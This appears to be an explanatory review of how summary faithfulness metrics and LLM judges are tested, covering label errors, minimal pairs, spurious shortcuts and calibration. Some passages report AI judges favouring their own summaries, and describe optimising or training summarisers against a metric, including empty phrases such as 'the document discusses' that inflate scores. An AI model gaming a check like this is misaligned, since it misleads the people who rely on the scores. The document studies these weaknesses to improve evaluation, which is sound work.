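Some of a judge's apparent mistakes come from errors in the benchmark's labels. Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark, because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% wrongly labelled. Their score of 86.4 is not comparable with the leaderboard scores because they used cleaned data and a different measure.

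Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, reviewed news summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the human label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one collection and 55 of 63 from SummEval. But the reviewers were two of the researchers, and they read the models' reasons before deciding. The UniSumEval annotators often accepted a machine's suggestion even when it was wrong, so the models may have influenced these reviewers too.

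### Long documents

A summary of a long text is harder to check because the evidence may be anywhere in it. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the inexpensive model's balanced accuracy fell from 80.2% for documents under 200 words to 74.7% for those of 800 words or more, and GauntletScore's fell from 81.0% to 77.4%. The mix of collections also changed with length, so length may not be the only cause.

Zhong and Litman studied more than 1,500 summaries of government reports, scientific papers, stories, meetings and other long texts, some averaging over 7,000 words. For one of their four collections, they calculated the correlation with human faithfulness scores separately for three kinds of summariser:

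| Checker | Older programs | Open language models | Proprietary language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The proprietary summarisers were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, and the judges were of a similar generation, so the table doesn't describe the best judges of late 2026. But it shows that a checker can track human scores well for older summaries and fail almost completely on newer ones. Errors in the newer summaries were rarer and often subtler.

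False alarms were a problem here as well. Annotators found errors in 392 of the 5,299 sentences in this collection, but FineSurE flagged 1,129. The annotators had judged about three quarters of the flagged sentences faithful.

A summary can name a character correctly but describe him falsely. In one of the subtle errors, GPT-3.5 described Starrett Blade as "a space pirate" in its summary of a story. The story's opening sentence is easy to misread this way because it says Blade is trapped by the most feared space pirate, but later passages make clear that he hunts pirates. GPT-4o detected the error, but Gemini, FineSurE and most of the other checkers did not.

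### Relation errors compared with other errors

Zhong and Litman also counted how many errors of each type the checkers found in that collection. For each error type, the table shows the share of sentences containing that error that a checker flagged.

| Error type | Sentences | AlignScore | FineSurE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | 50 | 46.0% | 84.0% |
| Information not in the source | 212 | 42.5% | 64.6% |
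| Wrong relation | 27 | 40.7% | 66.7% |

FineSurE, which prompts a language model, found more errors of all three types than AlignScore did. It found a smaller share of relation errors than of entity errors, but there were only 27 relation errors, so its true detection rate for them could plausibly be from about 48% to 81%. "Wrong entity" can include a real name in the wrong place, so neither of the first two rows isolates invented names.

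*InFi-Check* has a harder test, in which the judge must name the type of error in a claim. The researchers planted the errors with a language model and checked the 519 test examples by hand. GPT-5 correctly named 64% of predicate errors and 57% of entity errors, but only 17% of false causal or temporal links. OpenAI's o3 named none of them correctly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 27%.

A judge could notice a reversed cause and still call it a predicate error, so these percentages don't measure how often judges detect errors. GPT-5 also labelled only 41% of the error-free claims as having no error, which suggests its standards differed from the researchers'.

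The project's own model, InFi-Checker, correctly named at least 87% of the false links. Its training examples came from the same process as the test examples, which gave it a large advantage. On the FRANK summaries, whose errors occurred naturally, its balanced accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-5.

Summaries of conversations are also difficult for language models to judge. Ramnath and colleagues tested models on the speaker mix-ups, wrong links and other errors that their annotators had found, and concluded that the models did "only moderately well". The models detected hallucinations better when the prompt defined the error types. None of these studies measures how often the strongest models of late 2026 catch relation errors in ordinary summaries.

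### Cost, prompts and self-preference

Si and colleagues report that checking 1,200 claims cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and $0.10 with FaithLens. At those rates, a million claims would cost about $12,750 and $83, respectively. Splitting summaries into claims adds to the cost, because a program must write the claims and a judge must check each one.

Extra reasoning can be worth the cost. DeepSeek-V3.2's average macro-F1 was 76.8 without a reasoning step and 84.4 with one, while the cost of the 1,200 checks rose only from $0.80 to $1.20.

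A system can also save money by using an expensive judge only for uncertain cases. GauntletScore's two inexpensive models settled 20% of the LLM-AggreFact claims with 98.7% accuracy, but the larger model still had to judge the rest. Another option is to combine small models. Hobbs and Hinson report that RAIM, a 2026 system that combines ten of them, scored about 2.9 points below a leading model at about 1/64 of the price.

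Small changes to a prompt can affect the results as much as switching models. *InFi-Check* reports balanced accuracy on FRANK with and without one worked example in the prompt. The example raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score (without reasoning) from 67.0% to 77.1%, lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 65.9% to 63.4% and left GPT-4.1's unchanged at 75.2%. Using the same prompt for every model may therefore favour some of them.

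One remedy is to choose the prompt using separate data and leave it unchanged for the final test, as Hobbs and Hinson did. This prevents researchers from picking whichever prompt does best on the test, but the chosen prompt may still work poorly on other kinds of document.

A judge may also favour its own summaries. Min and colleagues measured this by taking the score a model gave its own summaries and subtracting the average score other models gave them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than the other judges did, while Llama-3.1-70B rated its own less favourably. Because the comparison uses other models' scores, it can't establish which judge was closer to the truth.

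Using a different model from the one that wrote the summary avoids direct self-evaluation, and using judges from several providers makes the result less dependent on one model's biases. Neither step removes mistakes that the models share. A judge may also rely on information from its training instead of the source, whoever wrote the summary.

### Signals from the generating model

A judge examines a finished summary. The model that wrote it can provide additional evidence, because some false statements come from uncertainty during writing.

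The cheapest signal is the probability the model gave to each token. For a summary with m tokens, the average log-probability is:

(1/m) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the source document and yₜ is token t of the summary. In "Erik Dahl said Norbank would buy Eurofin", a low probability for "Erik" might mean that the model almost wrote "Ana", or that there were several good ways to begin the sentence. Averaging over the whole summary makes one doubtful name even harder to detect. Comparing probabilities with and without the source, as Cao and colleagues did for entities, gives more information about where a name came from.

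Another signal is agreement between repeated samples. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, generates several responses and measures how much they contradict each other. Semantic entropy, from 2024, groups responses by meaning so that different wordings of the same answer count as agreement. If p(c) is the share of responses in group c, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Suppose a model summarises the Norbank story ten times. If all ten summaries name Silva as the speaker, H is 0. If nine name Silva and one names Dahl, H is 0.33 (using natural logarithms), and if they split evenly, it is 0.69. High entropy suggests high model uncertainty about the speaker. But if all ten name Dahl, H is again 0, although every summary is wrong.

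Sampled summaries also differ because they select different facts, so a statement that appears in only one sample may be faithful but unimportant. Wang and colleagues built summaries from the best sentences of several drafts and expected supported content to recur more often than unsupported content. They also scored each sentence against the source rather than assume that repeated content was correct.

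The remaining signals come from inside the model. Huang and Lane describe LLM-Check, which uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), its output probabilities and its attention, meaning how strongly it draws on each earlier token. Another method, from 2025, uses irregular attention patterns to locate unsupported words. These methods need access to the model's internal calculations, which users of commercial models usually don't have. They are also indirect, since a model can assign a high probability to a statement that the source contradicts. A program could still use them to choose which sentences a slower judge should check first.

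## How can a faithfulness metric itself be tested?

How well a metric agrees with human scores depends heavily on which summaries researchers use. Most SummEval summaries have the top consistency score, so a program that accepted every summary would be right 81.6% of the time. Atasoy and colleagues compared two language models with the original labels and found that GPT-5 Mini was right 88.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.9%, only about seven and five points better than accepting every summary.

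The two models did about equally well on QAGS-C, a set of 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries, with accuracies of 86.0% and 87.7%. Since 51.9% of those summaries are unfaithful, a program that labeled every summary unfaithful would have been right only 51.9% of the time. High accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones than it would be on a set where nearly all the summaries have the same label.

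Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, call this kind of false success a "mirage". They tested metrics on dialogue and question answering, not on summaries. On two sets of dialogue responses, two metrics labelled every response a hallucination. Because most of the responses were hallucinations, these metrics seemed to agree with much better ones. GPT-4 had the best average agreement with human labels, 0.74. However, the study used one statistic for metrics with yes-or-no verdicts and another for those with graded scores, so its averages give only a rough ranking.

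A metric that always gives the same answer scores only 50% on balanced accuracy, but metrics with similar scores can still judge claims very differently. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo on 14 sets of claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracies averaged 77.4% and 76.2%. Yet on five of the sets, both metrics flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. On a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while the two rates were nearly reversed for Bespoke-MiniCheck.

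Ranking summarisation systems is easier than judging single summaries. Suppose people find errors in 10 of system A's summaries and 20 of system B's. A metric that flags the same number from each system, but none of the same summaries, ranks the systems correctly but is wrong about every summary it flags. In Godbole and Jia's tests, no metric reversed a clear difference between two systems. But GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of interview summaries with an unsupported claim by as much as 29.8 percentage points for one system.

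### Shortcuts that resemble faithfulness

A metric can also agree with human scores because it measures something else that happens to go with faithfulness. Durmus and colleagues call such a feature a spurious correlate. It is a feature S(x, y) that tracks the human scores H in the usual test data but not in a carefully constructed test set. They say a metric F is spuriously correlated with S if:

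1. F tracks H in the usual data but not in the constructed set.
2. F still tracks S in the constructed set.

For example, suppose a set of chatbot responses contains only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would seem to measure response quality very well on this set, but it would fail on grammatical responses that varied in quality.

For summarisation, they examined density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its source. Copied text is usually faithful, but density can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. The table shows results for the 16 programs in SummEval. Its last column covers only programs with a human faithfulness score above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30, which were faithful without copying very long passages.

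| Metric | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with density | Pairs of programs ranked correctly | Correct within the faithful, less copied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | close to the arc method's | – | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| Goyal and Durrett's arcs | 0.38 | 0.76 | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | not reported | 0.28 | 85.3% | 59.2% |

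FactCC and the arc method correlated more strongly with density than with human judgements, and neither ranked programs better than density did. Within the restricted group, all three did worse than chance. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the programs in the group have similar faithfulness scores and are harder to rank with any metric.

To build the metric in the last row, Durmus and colleagues added a second task to a FactCC-style model. One part of the model predicted faithfulness, and another predicted density from the same internal numbers. Training changed those numbers to make density harder to predict. The resulting metric did better in both ranking tests, which suggests that reliance on copying had caused some of the errors, although 59.2% is still not a high success rate.

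A metric can also rely on length as a shortcut. On a set of chat responses, the dialogue metric USL-H had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores and 0.51 with response length.

A shortcut such as word overlap may still work well when the errors are of a kind it can detect. Schmidtová and colleagues compared metrics on 120 hotel highlights, each checked for errors by about 20 people. The share of words a highlight had in common with the hotel description correlated at 0.63 with the human judgements, better than BERTScore (0.57), another embedding method (0.12) and an older entailment model (0.08). Only a newer entailment model did better, at 0.67, and with 120 examples that lead could easily be due to chance.

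Word overlap is well suited to catching errors like the one in a Dubai hotel's highlight that promised views across the Hudson River. It would not detect a false statement made from the hotel description's own words, and Schmidtová and colleagues note that negation can easily mislead it. Godbole and Jia found a similar weakness in much newer metrics. In summaries and long answers, these metrics caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most word pairs with the source. They also rejected many supported claims that were worded very differently from the source.

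### Optimising summaries against a metric

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general objection. A summarisation program can be written as a function θ(x, y) that scores a possible summary y of a source x, together with a search for the summary with the highest score:

ŷ = argmax θ(x, y), taken over all possible y

A reference-free metric M(x, y) takes a source text x and a summary y and returns a number, as a summarisation model θ does. Searching for the summary that maximises M instead of θ turns the metric into a summarisation program, and by definition no other program can score higher on that metric. A reference-based metric can't be used this way, because the program doesn't have the reference when it generates the summary.

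Searching every possible summary for the one a metric scores highest is impossible, but approximate searches work. Deutsch and colleagues optimised QuestEval by repeatedly adding whichever source sentence raised the score most. The resulting summaries scored higher on QuestEval than those of every system in two collections, but in one of the collections they were among the worst by ROUGE-2. Nearly all the ordinary machine summaries also scored higher on QuestEval than the human-written references.

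They then used the optimised summaries as references. The similarity between a system's summaries and these references had an average correlation of 0.88 with the system's QuestEval score. The metric was therefore close to measuring similarity to its own best output, and could penalise a system for writing something better.

Only part of this argument applies to a metric that checks faithfulness alone. The equivalence still applies, because it holds for any function of x and y. But a perfect faithfulness metric would correctly give the top score to every faithful summary, even an unhelpful one. Knowing in advance how to get the highest score is a problem only if people treat the score as a measure of how good the summary is overall.

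The QuestEval experiment also mainly tests overall quality, because QuestEval rewards coverage as well as faithfulness. The optimised summaries consisted entirely of source sentences, so they were almost certainly faithful. Their low ROUGE-2 scores reflect their choice of content. Some human-written references may have deserved low scores, since CNN/DailyMail references contain errors.

The danger that remains is that optimisation exploits a check's mistakes. Suppose a check passes 90% of faithful summaries and 30% of unfaithful ones. If 10% of a program's drafts are unfaithful and the check is used once as a filter, about 3.6% of the drafts that pass will be unfaithful:

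0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.036

If developers train the program to pass the check until every draft passes, the pass rate no longer shows how many drafts are faithful, because training rewards an unfaithful draft that passes as much as a faithful one. The developers would need people, or a check that wasn't used in training, to find out.

A model judging faithfulness could plausibly also favour summaries from similar models, because it may misread a passage in the same way they did. Deutsch and colleagues didn't test this. They accept that faithfulness has to be judged without a reference, and recommend using reference-free scores to diagnose a system's behaviour, not as a target to maximise.

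### Minimal pairs

A more direct test is to change one fact in a summary and see whether the score falls. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) contains 889 such minimal pairs. To make each pair, a paid annotator added exactly one error to a human-written reference summary from CNN/DailyMail, with as small an edit as possible. For 100 articles, annotators were asked for seven versions of the summary, each with a different type of error. For another 100, they could make any error.

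The researchers read every edit and corrected the label on the 16% whose error was not of the requested type. Some references were probably already unfaithful, but the edited version should always be worse.

The table shows how often each of five metrics scored a summary lower after people edited it to introduce a particular type of error. A tie counts as a failure. All five metrics, including ROUGE-2, compare the summary with the source.

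| Planted error | Pairs | BARTScore | Arcs | QAFactEval | ROUGE-2 | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate, intrinsic | 116 | 96.6% | 87.1% | 79.3% | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| Predicate, extrinsic | 76 | 94.7% | 84.2% | 86.8% | 63.2% | 60.5% |
| Entity, intrinsic | 128 | 93.0% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 65.6% | 61.7% |
| Entity, extrinsic | 115 | 97.4% | 93.9% | 90.4% | 86.1% | 59.1% |
| Circumstance, intrinsic | 82 | 85.4% | 86.6% | 81.7% | 51.2% | 63.4% |
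| Circumstance, extrinsic | 78 | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 79.5% | 59.0% |
| Coreference | 98 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 65.3% |

Intrinsic errors, whose wording comes from the source, were as a group harder than extrinsic ones for all 12 metrics in this part of the test. The gap was widest for scores that count shared words. ROUGE-2 was right for 77.7% of extrinsic errors but only 57.1% of intrinsic ones.

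Ma and colleagues didn't test an entity score, but the errors that could lower source precision are mainly extrinsic entity and circumstance errors, which make up about a third of the 889 pairs. Many of these errors don't involve a name, because BUMP's entity errors include changes to ordinary nouns and adjectives. In one pair, an elevator shaft becomes a staircase.

Errors that people chose freely could be subtler. One article reported that the footballer Jordan Henderson had signed a new contract and had urged a teammate to do the same. All 12 metrics gave a lower score when an editor changed "urged" to "discouraged", but only eight did when another editor wrote that Henderson "is considering signing". For a burglary story, changing the thieves' "communal elevator shaft" to a staircase lowered the scores from nine metrics, but changing "communal" to "private" lowered the scores from only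 four.

BARTScore had the best overall result in the table's test, 91.9%. However, its AUC for separating faithful from unfaithful summaries was only 0.60, compared with 0.72 for QAFactEval. Both can be true because scores can vary more between articles than within a pair. Suppose an error lowers one summary's score from 0.50 to 0.45 and another's from 0.80 to 0.75. The metric ranks both pairs correctly, but no cut-off separates the faithful summaries from the unfaithful ones. A user with a single summary and no corrected version needs a cut-off, so the AUC matters more to them.

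### Corrections, harmless edits and empty sentences

BUMP shows whether a score falls when a summary gets worse, but not whether it also falls after a harmless change. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested both, along with several other possible weaknesses, in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* The six metrics they tested were QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality) and a prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini for a score.

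The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict human faithfulness labels from surface features alone: shared word pairs, entity overlap, sentence similarity, the shares of new words and new sentences, and how much shorter the summary was than its source. They labeled examples "easy" if the network was confident and right, "hard" if it was confident and wrong, and "medium" otherwise.

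All six metrics did best on the easy examples. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv fell sharply even on medium examples, while the specially trained models and GPT-4o-mini fell less there but still did poorly on the hard ones. This suggests that good benchmark results depend partly on cases that need little understanding. Wrong human labels may also explain some of the fall. When a label is wrong, the surface features will often point to the right answer and disagree with the label, which makes the example count as hard. Mislabelled examples are therefore probably more common in the hard group.

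To compare edits, Ramprasad and Wallace used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal changes. They also had a language model rewrite the uncorrected summaries in ways that should not affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing, simplifying or substituting synonyms. A good metric should score the corrected version higher than the original, and the rewritten versions about the same as the original.

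QuestEval's scores hardly improved after corrections. Several other metrics changed more after harmless edits than after corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences rewritten with a negation that kept the meaning. GPT-4o-mini did best, although it was also somewhat sensitive to negation.

Adding an unrelated sentence from the source raised most metrics' scores, often by as much as correcting the error did. This is expected of a metric that averages over sentences, since an extra true sentence raises the average without removing the error.

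#### Raising scores with empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace also looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries. They used these to make the phrase "the document discusses", which isn't a complete sentence. They also wrote a sentence claiming that the summary agreed with the document.

When these phrases replaced a summary, they scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. In an example the researchers picked for its large effect, MiniCheck's score for a claim about the "structural memory" of water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. The phrases had little effect on GPT-4o-mini.

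Few summarisation programs would write such phrases by accident, but a program trained to maximise one of these scores could learn to write them. This is a practical example of the danger raised by Deutsch and colleagues' argument.

#### When the source contradicts what a judge has learned

GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace used claims from Wikipedia paired with false versions, and documents rewritten to agree with the false versions. If a rewritten document gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a summary that repeats this is faithful, while one that gives Canberra is true but unfaithful.

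With the rewritten documents, which contradicted what the model had learned, GPT-4o-mini scored the true but unsupported summary above the supported one in about 3% of cases. With ordinary documents, it scored an unsupported summary higher in only 0.2%. This error could matter for fiction, satire and recent news, where a judge's knowledge may not match the source. The result comes from one small 2024 model, so the rate for current judges may be quite different.

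#### Harmless edits in long documents

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the harmless edits on summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. UniEval's scores fell after equivalent negations in all three fields. AlignScore's scores fell sharply on legal summaries when GPT-4o paraphrased, shortened or negated them. MiniCheck's scores changed least, but their averages on the stories and scientific papers were already below 0.2, so they had little room to fall.

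Scores also depended on how much source text a metric received. For each summary sentence, the program retrieved the most similar source sentences. AlignScore's average for the unedited legal summaries was 0.36 when it received only those sentences and 0.64 when it also received the two sentences before and after each one, so a cut-off of 0.5 would give very different results in the two cases. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels and didn't check every edit by hand, so they measured how stable the scores were, not how often the scores were right.

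### Errors in the human labels

These comparisons are only as reliable as their labels. A summary with one false sentence is unfaithful by the usual definition, but people who give one label to a whole summary may not apply the definition strictly. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this by having five language models label every sentence in four benchmarks. For each summary, they then calculated the minimum of the sentence labels, which is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful, and the mean, which gives partial credit. For a summary with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

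On two benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the correlations on one of these benchmarks were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. On the other two benchmarks, the mean correlated at least as well as the minimum for three of the five models.

Zhang and colleagues checked 492 sentences by hand and calculated that the models' error rates were too low to explain the pattern. Such errors would favour the mean even if people had been strict, because one mistaken sentence label can change the minimum from 1 to 0 but moves the mean only a little.

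They also looked directly for errors that human labellers had missed. In one benchmark, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, compared with between 2% and 14% in the other three. An annotator reviewed 78 flagged sentences across the four benchmarks and agreed that 61 were unfaithful.

These results mean that the metric that agrees best with the labels may not be the most accurate. If a summary with one false sentence is labeled faithful, a metric that makes the same mistake will agree with the label better than one that correctly rejects the summary.

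When Peisakhovsky and colleagues re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier collection had labelled consistent, they too found missed errors, in 128 of the summaries. They reviewed possible errors that a language model had flagged, which helps to find real ones but may also have influenced their judgement.

People can also mark errors that aren't there. In a second part of the hotel study, Schmidtová and colleagues paid 124 people to mark the exact words that were wrong. Only 24% passed two attention checks. When experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages, 32 contained no error. The problem was worse for longer hotel descriptions, probably because people marked details they had failed to find in the text. Language models didn't solve the problem, since GPT-4o marked far too many errors and OpenAI's o3-mini marked too few.

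### Calibrating scores

A user also needs to know what a particular score means. A score is calibrated if its value matches the average result it is supposed to predict. Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, define this as:

E[T | Y = p] = p

Here Y is the metric's score, T is the target and p is any value from 0 to 1. For example, summaries with a score of 0.85 should have an average target value of 0.85.

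To calibrate a metric, Liu and colleagues sort the summaries into groups with similar content and fit a separate isotonic regression to each group. Isotonic regression replaces raw scores with values that never decrease as the raw score rises. Suppose four summaries in one group have raw scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and target values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The middle two targets are in the wrong order, so the method gives both their average, 0.4. The calibrated scores are then 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9.

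Calibration makes a score easier to interpret but can't add information. If a summary with swapped roles has a higher raw score than a faithful one in the same group, its calibrated score can't be lower. This study also calibrated scores against another automatic score, such as FineSurE's, so good calibration shows agreement with that metric rather than with people.

A simpler option for a user with some human labels is to use them to set the metric's cut-off. Godbole and Jia chose the cut-off that brought the metric's estimated error rate on labelled examples as close as possible to the real one. This consistently made its estimates of systems' error rates more accurate. The labelled examples need to be of the same kind as the texts to be checked, since a cut-off that works for news may fail on legal summaries.

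### A test for a particular use

Anyone planning to rely on a metric can combine these methods in a small test. Fifty documents similar to those the metric will be used on are enough to reveal large weaknesses. Each document needs a short summary that two people have compared with it sentence by sentence, and an unchecked published reference is not a safe substitute.

Next, make several copies of each summary with exactly one error each. Take this invented source:

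> Judge Lena Roth fined the port of Halden €2 million on Monday after an oil spill. The port's director, Omar Vik, said it would appeal.

A faithful summary is "Judge Lena Roth fined the port of Halden €2 million after an oil spill. Director Omar Vik said the port would appeal." The table shows one edit for each type of error and whether that edit would lower source precision.

| Error | Edited part of the summary | Does source precision fall? |
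|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | The port of Halden fined Judge Lena Roth €2 million | No |
| Wrong speaker | Judge Lena Roth said the port would appeal | No |
| Event status | Director Omar Vik said the port had appealed | No |
| Negation | Director Omar Vik said the port would not appeal | No |
| Wrong order | fined the port of Halden €2 million before an oil spill | No |
| Wrong number | fined the port of Halden €20 million | No |
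| Invented name | fined the port of Bergen €2 million | Yes |

The invented name, "Bergen", is a useful control because a metric that catches it but misses the other six is doing little more than checking entities.

Then make harmless copies of the same summaries to measure false alarms:

- Paraphrase: "A court penalised the port of Halden".
- Passive voice: "The port of Halden was fined €2 million by Judge Lena Roth".
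- Equivalent negation: "Director Omar Vik said the port would not let the fine go unchallenged".
- Omission: leave out the amount of the fine.

A language model can write the copies, preferably one that isn't also being tested as a judge. A person should still read each copy without seeing its scores, and discard it if it contains a second error or if an edit meant to be harmless has changed the meaning.

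Choose the cut-off or prompt on other documents, and keep it fixed. Then run the metric on all the originals and copies and calculate separately for each type of edit:

Detection rate = flagged copies with that error / all copies with that error

False alarm rate = flagged copies with that harmless edit / all copies with that harmless edit

It also helps to record how many of the unedited summaries the metric flags. If it flags 20% of the originals and 22% of the paraphrases, paraphrasing is not the main problem. For each pair, the results should also show whether the score fell, rose or stayed the same. Ties should be counted separately, because failing to detect an edit is a different error from scoring it in the wrong direction.

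Testing 50 copies of each type gives approximate results. If a metric catches 40 of 50 swapped roles, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. With 200 copies and the same success rate, the range would be about 74% to 85%.

Two further tests take little extra work. One adds "The document discusses" to the unfaithful copies to check whether an empty phrase raises their scores. The other changes a well-known fact in a few sources, then compares the scores of a summary that repeats the change and one that gives the real fact. A judge that relies on the source should score the summary that repeats the change higher.

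The detection rates don't show what share of errors the metric will catch in real use, because the test contains equal numbers of each error type. An evaluator can estimate that share by labeling a sample of real summaries by hand and weighting each detection rate by how common the error is. If 20% of real errors are invented names and 80% are false relations, a metric that catches 95% of planted invented names and 60% of planted false relations should catch about 67% of real errors (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6). If it catches far fewer in the real sample, the planted errors were probably too easy to detect.
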